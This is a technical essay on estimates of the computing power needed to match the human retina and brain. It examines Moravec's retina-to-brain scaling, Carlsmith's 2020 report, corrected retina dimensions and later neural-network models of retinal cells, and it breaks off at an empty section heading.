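# Estimates of the computing power needed to match the human retina and brain, and the case for robot successors

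## What is being estimated, and what is claimed about successors

Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to work out how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the first. His best-known method was to estimate the computing power needed to do the work of the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and then scale that estimate up to the whole brain. He also believed that machines with that much computing power would become humanity's heirs.

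He made both claims as early as 1978, in the essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He compared the computers of the day with nervous systems and argued that electronics could soon close the gap. He concluded that intelligent machines would complete a revolution in the nature of life, in which something much faster might replace evolution by DNA and natural selection.

The claim about computing is an engineering claim that some amount of computing power, given the right program, is enough to match the brain. The claim about successors is a prediction that machines will replace people as the main bearers of civilisation, which raises the question of whether people should welcome that. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, because a computer as fast as a brain might never get the right software, or might get it and remain a tool that people own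 and switch off. The prediction could also be right even if the estimate of computing power is wrong. Moravec thought in the late 1990s that computers were doubling in performance every year, and at that pace an estimate a thousand times too low would make a forecast only about ten years too early.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) defines matching the brain purely by inputs and outputs. Its author, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than thirty experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. One of his sample tasks is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to take up to a week to review a paper submitted to *Nature*, about as well as an average reviewer would. The definition leaves out whether the machine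 is conscious, whether it matters morally and whether it could be the continuation of a particular person, so a hardware estimate alone cannot settle whether a machine could be an heir in a sense worth caring about. Even on the narrow question there is little agreement. The published figures Carlsmith surveys range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, with the highest for a simulation that follows single molecules.

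Moravec came to the subject through his work in the early 1970s on simple stereoscopic robot vision, in which a computer compares two views of a scene to judge depth. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his PDP-10 mainframe was far too slow to do even this in real time, so he reasoned that matching a whole nervous system must be further off still. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought that existing computers were already fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, estimates of the brain's computing power are of little use for forecasting.

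### The retina as a measuring stick

A human brain has around 100 billion neurons, which are cells specialised for signalling. A neuron receives signals mostly through its dendrites, which branch out from the cell body, and sends them along a long fibre called the axon. It keeps a voltage across its outer membrane by pumping charged atoms in and out. If the voltage crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, more charge flows in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. At its far end the axon splits into branches, each of which meets another cell at a synapse. A spike arriving there can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next cell's voltage up or down. Neuroscientists often summarise the size of this push as a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse,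 which is one of the ways brains learn.

The retina is a small, outlying part of this system. *Pluripotent Stem Cells for Retinal Tissue Engineering*, a review of attempts to grow retinal tissue, describes it as part of the central nervous system, with five main types of neuron in three layers and two layers of synapses between them. Light passes through the transparent inner layers before reaching the photoreceptors, the cells at the back that detect it. The retina has about 100 million photoreceptors, according to *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems*. About 95 per cent are rods, which work in dim light. The rest are cones, which need brighter light and provide colour and fine detail.

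A photoreceptor responds to light by changing how much of a signalling chemical it releases. In the first layer of synapses, this change affects bipolar cells, which carry the signal inwards, and horizontal cells, which spread sideways and link neighbouring parts of the image. In the second layer, bipolar cells pass the signal to ganglion cells, while amacrine cells make further connections between them. About a million ganglion cell axons form the optic nerve and carry the retina's output to the brain as spikes.

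The signals of roughly 100 million cells have to leave the retina through a million fibres, so the retina has to process the image first rather than forward what each photoreceptor detects. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes each fibre as signalling differences in brightness within one patch of the image, either across space, which mark edges, or over time, which usually indicate motion. This description is a simplification. Moravec works with five kinds of neuron, while *Cannabinoids Regulate Sensory Processing in Early Olfactory and Visual Neural Circuits* puts the number of distinct types at fifty or more, which suggests that the retina does more than detect edges and motion.

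Moravec appears to understate the area of the human retina, which he describes as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. The thickness is about right, but the retina covers roughly 72 per cent of the inside of a sphere 22 millimetres across, or about eleven square centimetres. The error doesn't affect his account of what the retina does, but it matters when comparing the retina with the brain by size.

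One reason to start with the retina, rather than with a part of the brain that does more of what people call thinking, is that it is easier to study. It sits at the edge of the nervous system, where experimenters can reach it even in living animals. It also gets few signals back from the brain, so most of the early processing of an image has to happen within it, and a researcher can treat it as a device that takes in light and puts out spikes. Moravec adds that its function is straightforward by the standards of the brain. This matters because nobody can say how much computing a job takes without knowing what the job is, and Carlsmith found that neuroscientists do not know what task most neural circuits perform, especially away from the senses and the control of movement.

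The retina also appealed to Moravec because programmers of robot vision had already written software that found edges and motion in video images, and they could count the instructions it used. If the retina and the program do the same work, the count shows how much computing is equivalent to a given amount of nerve tissue. The weak points are the assumption that they do the same work and the assumption that the rest of the brain resembles the retina closely enough for the same ratio to apply. The retina may be unusual because of the same features that make it convenient to study.

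### MIPS and FLOP/s

Moravec measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). An instruction is one step that a processor carries out, such as adding two whole numbers, fetching a value from memory or jumping to another part of the program. A million MIPS is 10^12 instructions per second.

Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, rated animals, people and specialised machines in MIPS by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used 256 special-purpose chips to examine 200 million chess positions a second. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives an average of about 16,000 instructions per position for chess programs on ordinary computers. An ordinary computer would therefore have needed 200 million × 16,000,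 or 3.2 × 10^12, instructions per second to keep up, which is about 3 million MIPS. Moravec gave Deep Blue that rating for chess and only about a thousand MIPS for general-purpose work. Brains do not execute instructions, so a brain's rating, like Deep Blue's rating for chess, is the speed a programmable machine would need to mimic the brain's behaviour.

More recent authors mostly use FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations a machine performs each second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation.

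MIPS and FLOP/s have no fixed conversion rate. Many instructions do no arithmetic. A processor without floating-point circuits needs a series of instructions to multiply two floating-point numbers, while a single instruction on a modern graphics chip can carry out many multiplications at once. Carlsmith says that he did not investigate how the various units in the literature compare with FLOP/s, and when he compares Moravec's figure with his own, he assumes that one calculation is about one FLOP. That is reasonable for rough work, but a small gap between an estimate in MIPS and one in FLOP/s may come entirely from the units.

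Both measures also leave out other things a computer needs, including enough memory to store the data and enough bandwidth to fetch it in time. Without these, even a fast processor sits idle. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a very large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, so a computer that matches one of his FLOP/s figures would not necessarily be able to do what a brain does.

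### Enough, the minimum and the equivalent

Carlsmith looks for a number F such that, for any task a human brain can perform, a computer running at F FLOP/s could perform it with suitable software. The software may differ from task to task, and F need not be enough for a machine that combines the best human performance in every field at once. This is a more modest question than how much computing the brain "has" or is "equivalent" to, which people often ask as though it had a single answer.

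If an amount of computing power F is enough, so is any larger amount. F_min is the smallest amount that is enough. Showing that F is enough establishes that F_min ≤ F, but not how far below F the minimum lies.

Carlsmith explains this with an analogy. Suppose a town wants to build a brick bridge over its river and wonders whether it has enough bricks. The only comparable bridge anyone knows of is an old steel one. An engineer could study it, work out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel, and conclude that, say, 100,000 bricks would be enough. The minimum is then at most 100,000, but it could be far lower, because the engineer has examined one bridge and has not worked out the theoretical limits of bridge-building. Like the old bridge, the brain is the only known example of a system that does the job, and it may not be the most efficient one possible.

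Carlsmith finds that asking how much computing is *equivalent* to a brain is like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to, in that neither question has an answer until the asker says what they want to know. He sorts the possible meanings into four groups. The first is the computing required to perform the brain's tasks by any method, which is again the minimum and just as hard to infer from one example. The second is the computing required to perform them in a brain-like way, which depends on how brain-like someone decides the method must be. The third considers only systems that engineers or training processes could actually find, which raises many open questions about what is findable. The fourth relies on looser analogies with computers, and Carlsmith argues that these either reduce to one of the first two meanings or raise problems of their own.

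Moravec does not always keep these ideas separate. When he rates a brain by the smallest computer that could mimic it, he describes a minimum. But an instruction count from working vision programs shows only how many instructions were enough for those programs, and a better programmer might have used fewer. Carlsmith thinks it is not entirely clear which kind of equivalence Moravec meant, though he finds some support for the reading that the computer need only match the brain's performance, by any method.

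Evidence from the brain may sometimes give a more direct indication of the minimum computing power a task needs. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy at the time, told Carlsmith that he expected the brain to do at least some tasks nearly optimally while using most of its resources. If so, no design could do much better on those tasks. Carlsmith did not investigate the suggestion. Unless it is right, it is generally easier to argue that a given amount of computing would be enough than that anything less would fail.

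### Running a system and training it

All of this concerns running compute, the rate of computing, in FLOP/s, needed to operate a finished system. Most current AI systems also have a training compute, the total computing, in FLOP, used to train them on data.

Training a system can take far more computation than running it once, because training involves running it many times. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer just fast enough to classify ten images a second would have needed about three years to train it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, played almost five million games against itself during training.

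A computer that can run a brain-like system may therefore be far too small to create one. Moravec recognized a version of this problem in 1998. He expected large factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that would fit inside a robot, to do the learning and then copy the results into many cheaper machines. Each new robot could then start out fully educated, whereas each animal has to learn for itself. One round of training would serve all the robots, but it would have to happen before the first one worked, and an estimate of the computing power needed to run a brain does not include it.

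### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have estimated the computing power needed to match the brain in several ways. Scaling estimates, of which Moravec's is the best known, start with the computing power needed to imitate one part of the brain and scale it up to the whole. Counting estimates multiply the number of neurons or synapses by how often they are active and by the computation needed for each event. Other estimates calculate how much computing physics would allow on the brain's energy supply, or compare how quickly brains and computers move information internally. The machines built since Moravec's forecasts also provide evidence, mainly about whether hardware was ever the main obstacle. None of this is enough to support the claim about robot successors, which also depends on arguments about human culture and competition, about whether a person could survive a move from brain to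 machine, and about what would be lost if people gave way to robots.

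## Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain

A scaling estimate depends on a scaling factor, some measure of how many times larger the whole brain is than the part a program can imitate. Moravec published such estimates for more than twenty years. His figure for the retina hardly changed, but he did change the scaling factor, the number with the least evidence behind it.

### The visual system in PDP-10s

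Moravec's first version of the estimate covered the whole visual system. *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (Moravec, 1976) treats an image as a million points, based on the million or so fibres in the human optic nerve. Moravec assumed that the eye processes ten images a second, and attributed the detection of faster flicker to special mechanisms. He reckoned that the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles vision, is a thousand times as thick as the neurons that apply one simple operation, such as finding edges, to an image. He also assumed that the cortex computes as intensively as the retina throughout its thickness, so that it applies a thousand operations to each image, or 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 a second, each covering a million points.

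One of the simplest operations is subtracting the local average brightness from each point in an image. On Moravec's PDP-10, this took at least 10 seconds for an image of 256 by 256 points, even with a program hand-written in the machine's own instructions. An image of a million points is about 16 times larger and would need 160 seconds. Keeping up with the visual system would therefore take 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million, PDP-10s. Moravec reasoned that a programmable computer need not apply every operation to every part of every picture, so he divided this figure by ten and rounded down to 100,000 machines.

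A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second, so 100,000 of them come to 100,000 MIPS. At that speed, the program would have used about 160 instructions on each point. Applying one operation to a million points ten times a second would then require about 1,600 MIPS, which is close to Moravec's later estimate for the entire retina.

The total also depends on the programming language and how the hardware is wired. Moravec pointed out that the same operations would need 10 to 100 times as many machines if written in interpreted Lisp, a language popular with AI researchers. They would need far fewer if engineers took the PDP-10s apart and rewired the components for this one job.

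The figure of a thousand operations is the least certain part of the calculation, because Moravec inferred it from thickness and nobody had identified the operations one by one. He supposed that they happen in sequence, with successive layers producing more and more abstract representations, but a thousand successive operations are hard to fit into the time available. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, notes that a person can recognise an image in about a tenth of a second, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row at a millisecond each. Many of the operations would therefore have to run in parallel. This suggests that Moravec was wrong about the sequence, but it would not lower his estimate, since a thousand operations require as much computation in parallel as in sequence.

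Even if every step is right, the 100,000 machines match only the visual system. For the whole nervous system, Moravec used a separate estimate based on how fast neurons can switch, which gave about a million PDP-10s.

### A billion instructions a second for the retina

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988), this time starting with the retina alone. In *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book, he treats each ganglion cell as producing one result for its own patch of the image about ten times a second.

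Programs for finding spots, lines and motion in television pictures needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. The retina produces a million results ten times a second, so matching it takes

1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. This was about the speed of the Cray 2, the fastest commercial supercomputer of the time.

Moravec used the same three numbers in 1998 and got the same 1,000 MIPS. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he raised his estimate for one detection to a few hundred instructions and gave the total as "over 1,000 MIPS".

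The figure of 100 instructions seems sound for detecting edges and motion. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected Moravec's numbers for robot vision to be accurate. But the retina also anticipates where a moving object will be and adjusts its sensitivity to light levels that vary by about nine orders of magnitude over a day. Doing everything the retina does therefore presumably takes more than the billion instructions a second needed for edge and motion detection.

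The figure of ten results a second is more open to dispute. Moravec chose it because people can't tell separate images apart at faster rates. But Carlsmith notes that Moravec also acknowledges in *Mind Children* that people can see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. To preserve this ability everywhere in the image, a program would need to run several times faster.

Merkle used a rate of 100 a second. He assumed that a typical ganglion cell needs about 100 additions to perform a centre-surround computation, which compares the light in the middle of a patch with the light around it. Each of the million fibres then accounts for 100 × 100 = 10,000 additions a second, and the whole retina for 10^10. This is ten times Moravec's figure, entirely because of the higher rate. Merkle was counting analog additions, which are not the same as computer instructions, but the difference hardly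 matters at this level of precision.

Merkle scaled his retina estimate up to the whole brain by comparing numbers of nerve cells. He gave the retina 10^8 and the brain 10^10 to 10^12, or 100 to 10,000 times as many, so the brain would perform 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. He said this agreed well with Moravec's estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because Merkle's range spans a factor of 100 and the two estimates are not independent. Merkle thanked Moravec for his help, and he took part of his retina calculation from a private communication with Tom Binford, whom Moravec had thanked in his 1976 essay. If the brain has 10^11 neurons, as most later authors assume, Merkle's method gives 10^13 operations a second.

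### Counting neurons or measuring volume

Moravec also arrived at 10^13 in the 1980s, though not in the way he later remembered. The 1989 article says that the brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but takes up 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average. Moravec chose a "compromise factor" of 10,000, the geometric mean of the two ratios. Multiplying the retina's billion instructions a second by 10,000 gives 10^13, or 10 million MIPS. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) repeats the figures for the retina and the brain and cites *Mind Children* for them.

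In 2004, Moravec wrote that he had extrapolated by neuron count in the 1980s to get 10 trillion operations a second, and by volume in the 1990s to get 100 trillion. But neuron count alone gives only 1 trillion, because the brain's 10^11 neurons are 1,000 times the retina's 10^8, and 1,000 times a billion operations a second is 1 trillion. The compromise factor accounts for the remaining factor of ten. The 1989 article is probably the better guide, since Moravec wrote it within about a year of the book.

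Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec gave up the compromise and scaled by volume alone. His estimate for the retina was still 1,000 MIPS, and the brain was 100,000 times as large, so he estimated that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. People who cite him usually mean this figure.

His case for using volume starts from the size of neurons. If neurons could be smaller while using the same total energy and materials, evolution could have filled the same space with many more of them. The survival of large neurons suggests that they each do more work than small ones, perhaps in proportion to their size. Counting cells would miss this difference because it treats a tiny cell in the retina as equal to a large one in the cortex.

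Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who commented on the 1998 paper, thought that volumes could not be compared in this way and preferred to count neurons, because the two tissues differ in structure and face different constraints. Much of the brain's bulk, for example, consists of fibres that carry signals between regions, while most connections inside the retina are very short. If a neuron is large because it has a long axon, the extra volume carries information but doesn't necessarily do much processing.

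Moravec's summary of the assumption seems to fit Sandberg's method better. In *Ripples and Puddles* he wrote that all the brain's neurons seem to do about as much work as those in the visual system. Taken literally, this means that the work done by the brain and the retina is proportional to their number of neurons. That would give 10^12 instructions a second for the brain, but the same passage gives about 10^14.

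Scaling by neuron count has a serious problem too. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds about 69 billion neurons, some 80 per cent of the total, in about 10 per cent of the brain's volume. Most are very small granule cells with comparatively few synapses. Scaling by neurons would assign the cerebellum four-fifths of the brain's computing, rather than the tenth it would get from scaling by volume. According to reports Carlsmith cites, a few people who lack a cerebellum have only mild intellectual impairments, or none, though others are severely affected and movement often suffers. It would be odd if anyone could lack most of the brain's computing and be so little impaired, so neurons probably don't all count equally.

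Carlsmith worked out what Moravec's billion instructions a second for the retina would imply for the brain under five different ratios.

| Basis of comparison | Brain ÷ retina | Brain, instructions per second | Brain, millions of MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 1 to 10 |
| Volume | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 to 100 |
| Mass | 4,000 to 100,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 to 100 |
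| Energy use | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 |
| Synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 100 to 1,000 |

The choice of ratio can change the estimate by a factor of a thousand, far more than any disagreement over how many instructions it takes to detect an edge. The range for neurons depends on whether the count includes photoreceptors. The retina has about 10^8 signalling cells if they are included and some tens of millions if they are not.

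Scaling by synapse count gives the highest estimates because the retina has so few synapses relative to the brain. Carlsmith used an estimate of about a billion for the retina, or roughly ten per cell. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15, or 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. If most of the brain's computing happens at synapses, scaling by neuron count or volume gives estimates that are too low. But Carlsmith did not know where the retinal figure came from, so it is weak evidence for such a large correction.

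Energy use is not an independent check on mass, even though both give a ratio of about 4,000. The estimate of the retina's power consumption multiplies the tissue's weight by the energy each gram uses, and that weight is the same 0.4 grams that gives the low end of the range for mass. An error in that weight would make both ratios wrong.

### How big the retina is

The ranges for volume and mass are wide because people disagree about the size of the retina. Measuring the anatomy can settle that disagreement, but it can't settle how much work neurons do.

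Moravec put the retina's thickness at half a millimetre and its area at no more than one square centimetre, which gives a volume of at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times that maximum. His ratio of 100,000 would require a retina of 0.015 cubic centimetres, which at the same thickness has an area of 0.3 square centimetres, equal to a square about 5.5 millimetres on a side.

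The retina's real area is about eleven square centimetres. If it were half a millimetre thick, its volume would be 0.55 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be about 2,700 times as large. But half a millimetre may be too thick. The electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, whose dimensions Carlsmith used for the low end of his range, gave an average of 0.16 millimetres. At that thickness, the volume is about 0.18 cubic centimetres and the ratio about 8,500.

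Sarpeshkar's own ratio is lower, at about 4,000, because he put the retina's area at 25 square centimetres. That is too large for one eye, since a sphere 22 millimetres across has an inner surface of only about 15 square centimetres. It would be about right for both eyes together.

Moravec changed his dimensions for the retina in later versions of the estimate. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* describes the detecting circuitry, without the photoreceptors, as a patch a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide. Moravec gave the weight of this circuitry as 0.02 grams in a 2008 magazine article, which is quoted in *Early retirement — how soon?*, a blog post by the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times heavier, which brings the total to 75 million MIPS. Moravec rounded this up to 100 million.

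Leaving out the photoreceptors is reasonable, since they detect light and the vision programs did not have to do that. But the ratio is still too high. Nerve tissue weighs about a gram per cubic centimetre, so 0.02 grams of circuitry a tenth of a millimetre thick would cover two square centimetres, less than a fifth of the retina. Circuitry covering all eleven square centimetres would weigh about 0.11 grams, and the brain would be about 14,000 times heavier.

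The corrected volume ratio therefore lies between about 3,000 and 14,000, depending on how thick the tissue is and which layers count. Multiplying Moravec's 1,000 MIPS for the retina by this ratio gives 3 million to 14 million MIPS for the brain. His published figure is 7 to 37 times higher. The low estimate of 3 million MIPS is about what he said the largest supercomputers could already do in 1998.

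The correction also removes most of the disagreement between scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume. On Moravec's dimensions, the average brain neuron takes up 100 times as much space as a retinal one, so the choice of measure changes the answer a hundredfold. On the corrected dimensions, the difference is between about 3 and 14 times. Both measures then give around 10^12 or 10^13 instructions a second, and the 1988 compromise figure is closer to that range than the revision that replaced it. This doesn't show that 10^13 is right, because both measures could be wrong in the same direction. But even if we accept Moravec's method and his figure for the retina, brain volume doesn't justify an estimate of 100 million MIPS.

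### Whether the brain works like the retina

Whatever the ratio, the calculation assumes that the rest of the brain works like the retina. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges."

The retina learns less than most of the brain, although the neuroscientist E.J. Chichilnisky told Carlsmith that this is probably a difference of degree. Its cells have fewer connections, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction, while in the cortex they often loop back. The retina also has to fit inside the eye and stay transparent. Sandberg worried that such a specialised and stereotyped structure could bias the whole estimate.

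The estimate could be too low or too high. Extra connections and learning both suggest that brain tissue does more computing than the retina, which would make the estimate too low. Moravec suggested that evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into an average piece of brain because vision matters so much for survival, which would make the estimate too high. Markus Meister, who studies the retina, told Carlsmith that it is not particularly simplistic compared with other neural circuits. It probably has a hundred different cell types and uses almost every known neurotransmitter, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. Several other retina experts were also fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

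The Foresight Institute post raises three similar doubts. The retina is probably highly optimised, it doesn't learn, and, unlike the brain, it doesn't consist mainly of bundles of wiring. The writer treats Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound and reduces it by up to a factor of ten, giving 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second. The first and third doubts support a lower figure, because they imply that the brain does less computing per gram than the retina. The second supports a higher one, because a brain has to change itself as well as process signals, and a program that imitates it would need computing power for both.

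The differences between the retina and the brain make the estimate less certain, but they do not show whether it is too high or too low. Better knowledge of the retina would not help much, because the missing information is about the rest of the brain.

### A thousand neurons at a time

Moravec said his figure of 100 million MIPS was probably too small to simulate the brain cell by cell. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it leaves 1,000 instructions a second for each, and a real neuron can produce up to 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. A program simulating a neuron firing at that rate would have one instruction for each pulse.

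He meant the figure for very efficient programs that imitate what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. Each group would get 1,000 × 1,000 instructions a second, or 1 MIPS, and the brain has about 100 million such groups. The program for a group would ignore the individual cells and only have to turn the group's inputs into the right outputs. Edge detectors in robot vision already worked this way, finding edges without representing bipolar or amacrine cells.

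The groups in the retina are smaller and need much less computing. The retina has about 100 cells for every fibre in the optic nerve, and Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions a second for each fibre. That comes to 10 instructions a second per retinal cell, against 1,000 for the average brain neuron. The 1998 estimate therefore assumes that a neuron elsewhere in the brain needs as much computing as a hundred neurons in the retina. This is because Moravec scaled up by volume, using a brain-to-retina ratio of 100,000, when the ratio of neurons is 1,000.

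The same allowance of 1,000 instructions a second per neuron can be compared with the 1976 estimate, which dealt with vision directly. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec estimated that the visual cortex has ten billion neurons, which would need 10 million MIPS at that rate. His 1976 calculation gave 100,000 MIPS for the visual system, or 1.6 million before he applied the factor-of-ten reduction. The 1998 method therefore again gives the higher figure, by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 100.

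Since neuroscientists do not know what most circuits in the cortex do, nobody can say what short program would match a group of cells there, or whether one exists. If a group's behaviour depends on details of its individual cells that no short program can capture, a million instructions a second could be far too few. The estimate also can't be used for copying a particular person's brain by simulating its cells, because it assumes that the program can ignore most of those details.

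### A byte for each synapse

Moravec estimated the brain's memory as well as its speed. He held that the brain stores most of what it knows in its synapses, where molecular changes can put a synapse into different distinguishable states. He suggested 256 states per synapse, enough to store one byte. With 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes.

Moravec's estimates for the brain, 100 million megabytes of memory and 100 million MIPS, work out to one megabyte per MIPS. Computers had kept roughly the same ratio throughout their history, and he took the match as support for both numbers. Machines in the late 1940s had a few thousand bytes and did a few thousand calculations a second, while the largest supercomputers of 1998 could have a trillion bytes and do a trillion calculations a second. At this ratio, a computer takes roughly one second to run through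 its whole memory. Moravec thought that computers had settled there because people need them to respond on a human timescale, and that brains work on the same timescale.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the inputs are uncertain and the rule is loose enough to fit a wide range of figures for the brain. Moravec chose one byte as a convenient round number, and the count of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten. The speed figure depends on the volume ratio. With the corrected size of the retina, a brain with the same memory would take between about 7 and 37 seconds to run through it, which would still not look unusual next to real computers. Moravec's example is the early Apple Macintosh line, which kept the same half-MIPS speed while its memory grew from an eighth of a megabyte to four megabytes, raising the time to run through it from a quarter of a second to eight seconds.

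One byte per synapse may also be too little for a program that represents synapses individually. The 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights in Izhikevich's simulation are a hundred times Moravec's total. But Moravec's programs would not keep track of individual synapses or neurons. If a short program can do the work of a thousand neurons, a byte for every synapse it replaces may be far more memory than it needs.

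## Later models of the retina and visual cortex

Moravec's estimate of 1,000 MIPS covers programs that find edges and motion. Recordings from living retinas have since revealed many other functions, and researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes of ganglion cells directly. Taken at face value, those networks imply that a retina needs ten thousand to a hundred thousand times more computing power than Moravec estimated. The retina may need some of that extra power, but some may only reflect how researchers built the networks.

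### What else the retina computes

A retina keeps most of its function in a dish, so experimenters can project images onto it and record the spikes of its ganglion cells with electrodes. When an object moves across the image, certain ganglion cells fire near its leading edge, even though slow photoreceptors and synapses should make the wave of spikes trail behind it. Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, attributes this to the way bipolar and amacrine cells spread their inputs over the ganglion cell's dendrites.

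Another kind of experiment uses a regular series of flashes. The ganglion cells settle into a matching rhythm, and when the experimenter leaves out a flash, some of them respond to its absence.

Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, recorded from marmoset retinas while showing them fine gratings whose light and dark bars repeatedly swapped places. Each swap barely changes the total light in a cell's receptive field, the patch of the image it responds to, so a cell that simply added up the light would hardly react. But parasol cells typically fired at every swap, twice in each cycle of the grating. Midget cells, which have smaller receptive fields, behaved more like cells that simply add up the light.

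Other ganglion cells fire when an object moves differently from its background but stay silent when the whole scene moves together, as when the eye turns. According to *Computing Complex Visual Features with Retinal Spike Times*, several types are strongly suppressed during a rapid shift of gaze, and many cells fire a burst once the image comes to rest. Light levels vary far more over a day than the retina's spikes can represent, since a spiking neuron's output can vary by a factor of only about a hundred. The retina adapts by changing its sensitivity, mostly in the photoreceptors, over seconds to minutes.

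All this doesn't tell us how far Moravec's number was off, because a long list of functions need not require a long list of programs. Meister argues that one simple circuit, with different settings, produces nearly all of them. In its basic form the model has two steps:

B = K applied to S

G = sum of w × N(B) over many bipolar cells

S is the pattern of light. K is a filter that sets how much weight a bipolar cell gives to light at each point and recent moment, and B is the resulting signal. N is a function that lets increases in that signal through and blocks decreases. The ganglion cell's response, G, is the sum of what gets through, with a weight w for each bipolar cell.

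The grating experiment shows why N matters. When the bars swap places, some bipolar signals rise while others fall by about the same amount. If both reached the ganglion cell, they would cancel. Because N blocks the falling signals, only the rising ones arrive, and the cell fires. A fuller version of the model adds amacrine cells, which pool bipolar signals in the same way and mostly inhibit the ganglion cell. With suitable weights, that version reproduces the responses to objects that move against their background.

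There are about 40 types of ganglion cell, each with its own settings. Moravec counted a million fibres, so his estimate already includes every ganglion cell. The extra functions change the work each fibre's program has to do but don't add fibres. His allowance of 100 instructions, ten times a second, may be too small for that work, but Meister's model gives no reason to think it is too small by a factor of 100,000.

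### Networks trained to predict spikes

Virgili and Marre (2025) see the retina as further from being solved than Meister does. In *Retinal processing of natural scenes*, they argue that most of what researchers know comes from simple artificial stimuli, and that understanding of how the retina processes natural scenes is still limited. A single filter followed by a threshold can predict responses to some artificial stimuli but fails on natural ones. Two stages of filtering often work for still photographs that flash on and off, but moving natural scenes seem to need at least three, which is why researchers turned to deep neural networks.

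To train such a network, researchers first record ganglion cells while showing the retina images or a film. The network receives a short run of frames and predicts each cell's firing rate. A training program repeatedly compares the predictions with the recordings and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The researchers then test the network on footage that was not used in training. They usually show the retina this footage several times, because a real cell responds a little differently each time and no model can predict that variation.

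Carlsmith based his retina estimates on two such networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on ganglion cells from salamanders. Its predictions correlated with the cells' responses at more than 0.7, compared with a reliability of 0.8 for the retina itself. Batty and colleagues (2017) trained a recurrent network, which feeds some of its output back in at the next step, on primate cells. It captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's response that repeats when the same stimulus is shown again.

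At each step, the second network takes a patch of 31 × 31 pixels plus 50 numbers from its previous step, and passes them all to 50 units. This requires about 50,000 multiplications, each followed by an addition. A second layer requires another 5,000. One step therefore takes about 10^5 FLOP, counting multiplications and additions separately. Each step lasts 0.83 milliseconds, so the network runs 1,200 steps a second, which takes about 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumed one network for each ganglion cell, so a million cells require about 10^14 FLOP/s.

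The salamander network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one cell's output for one second. Nearly all of this computation is in early layers that many cells can share, so the amount per cell depends on how many share them. Carlsmith chose 2,500 cells, the number of pixels in the input, which gives about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell and 10^13 for the retina. He admitted he had no clear idea how to choose this number. A typical experiment records from 5 to 15 cells. If only ten cells shared each network, the estimate for the retina would be 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, 200 times as much.

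Carlsmith then multiplied both results by ratios of brain to retina, ranging from a thousand for neurons to a million for synapses. This gives an estimate for the brain of 10^16 to 10^19 FLOP/s from the salamander network and 10^17 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the primate network. Using the corrected volume ratio of 3,000 to 14,000 would narrow the combined range to between 3 × 10^16 and 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

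### Why the networks may be too big

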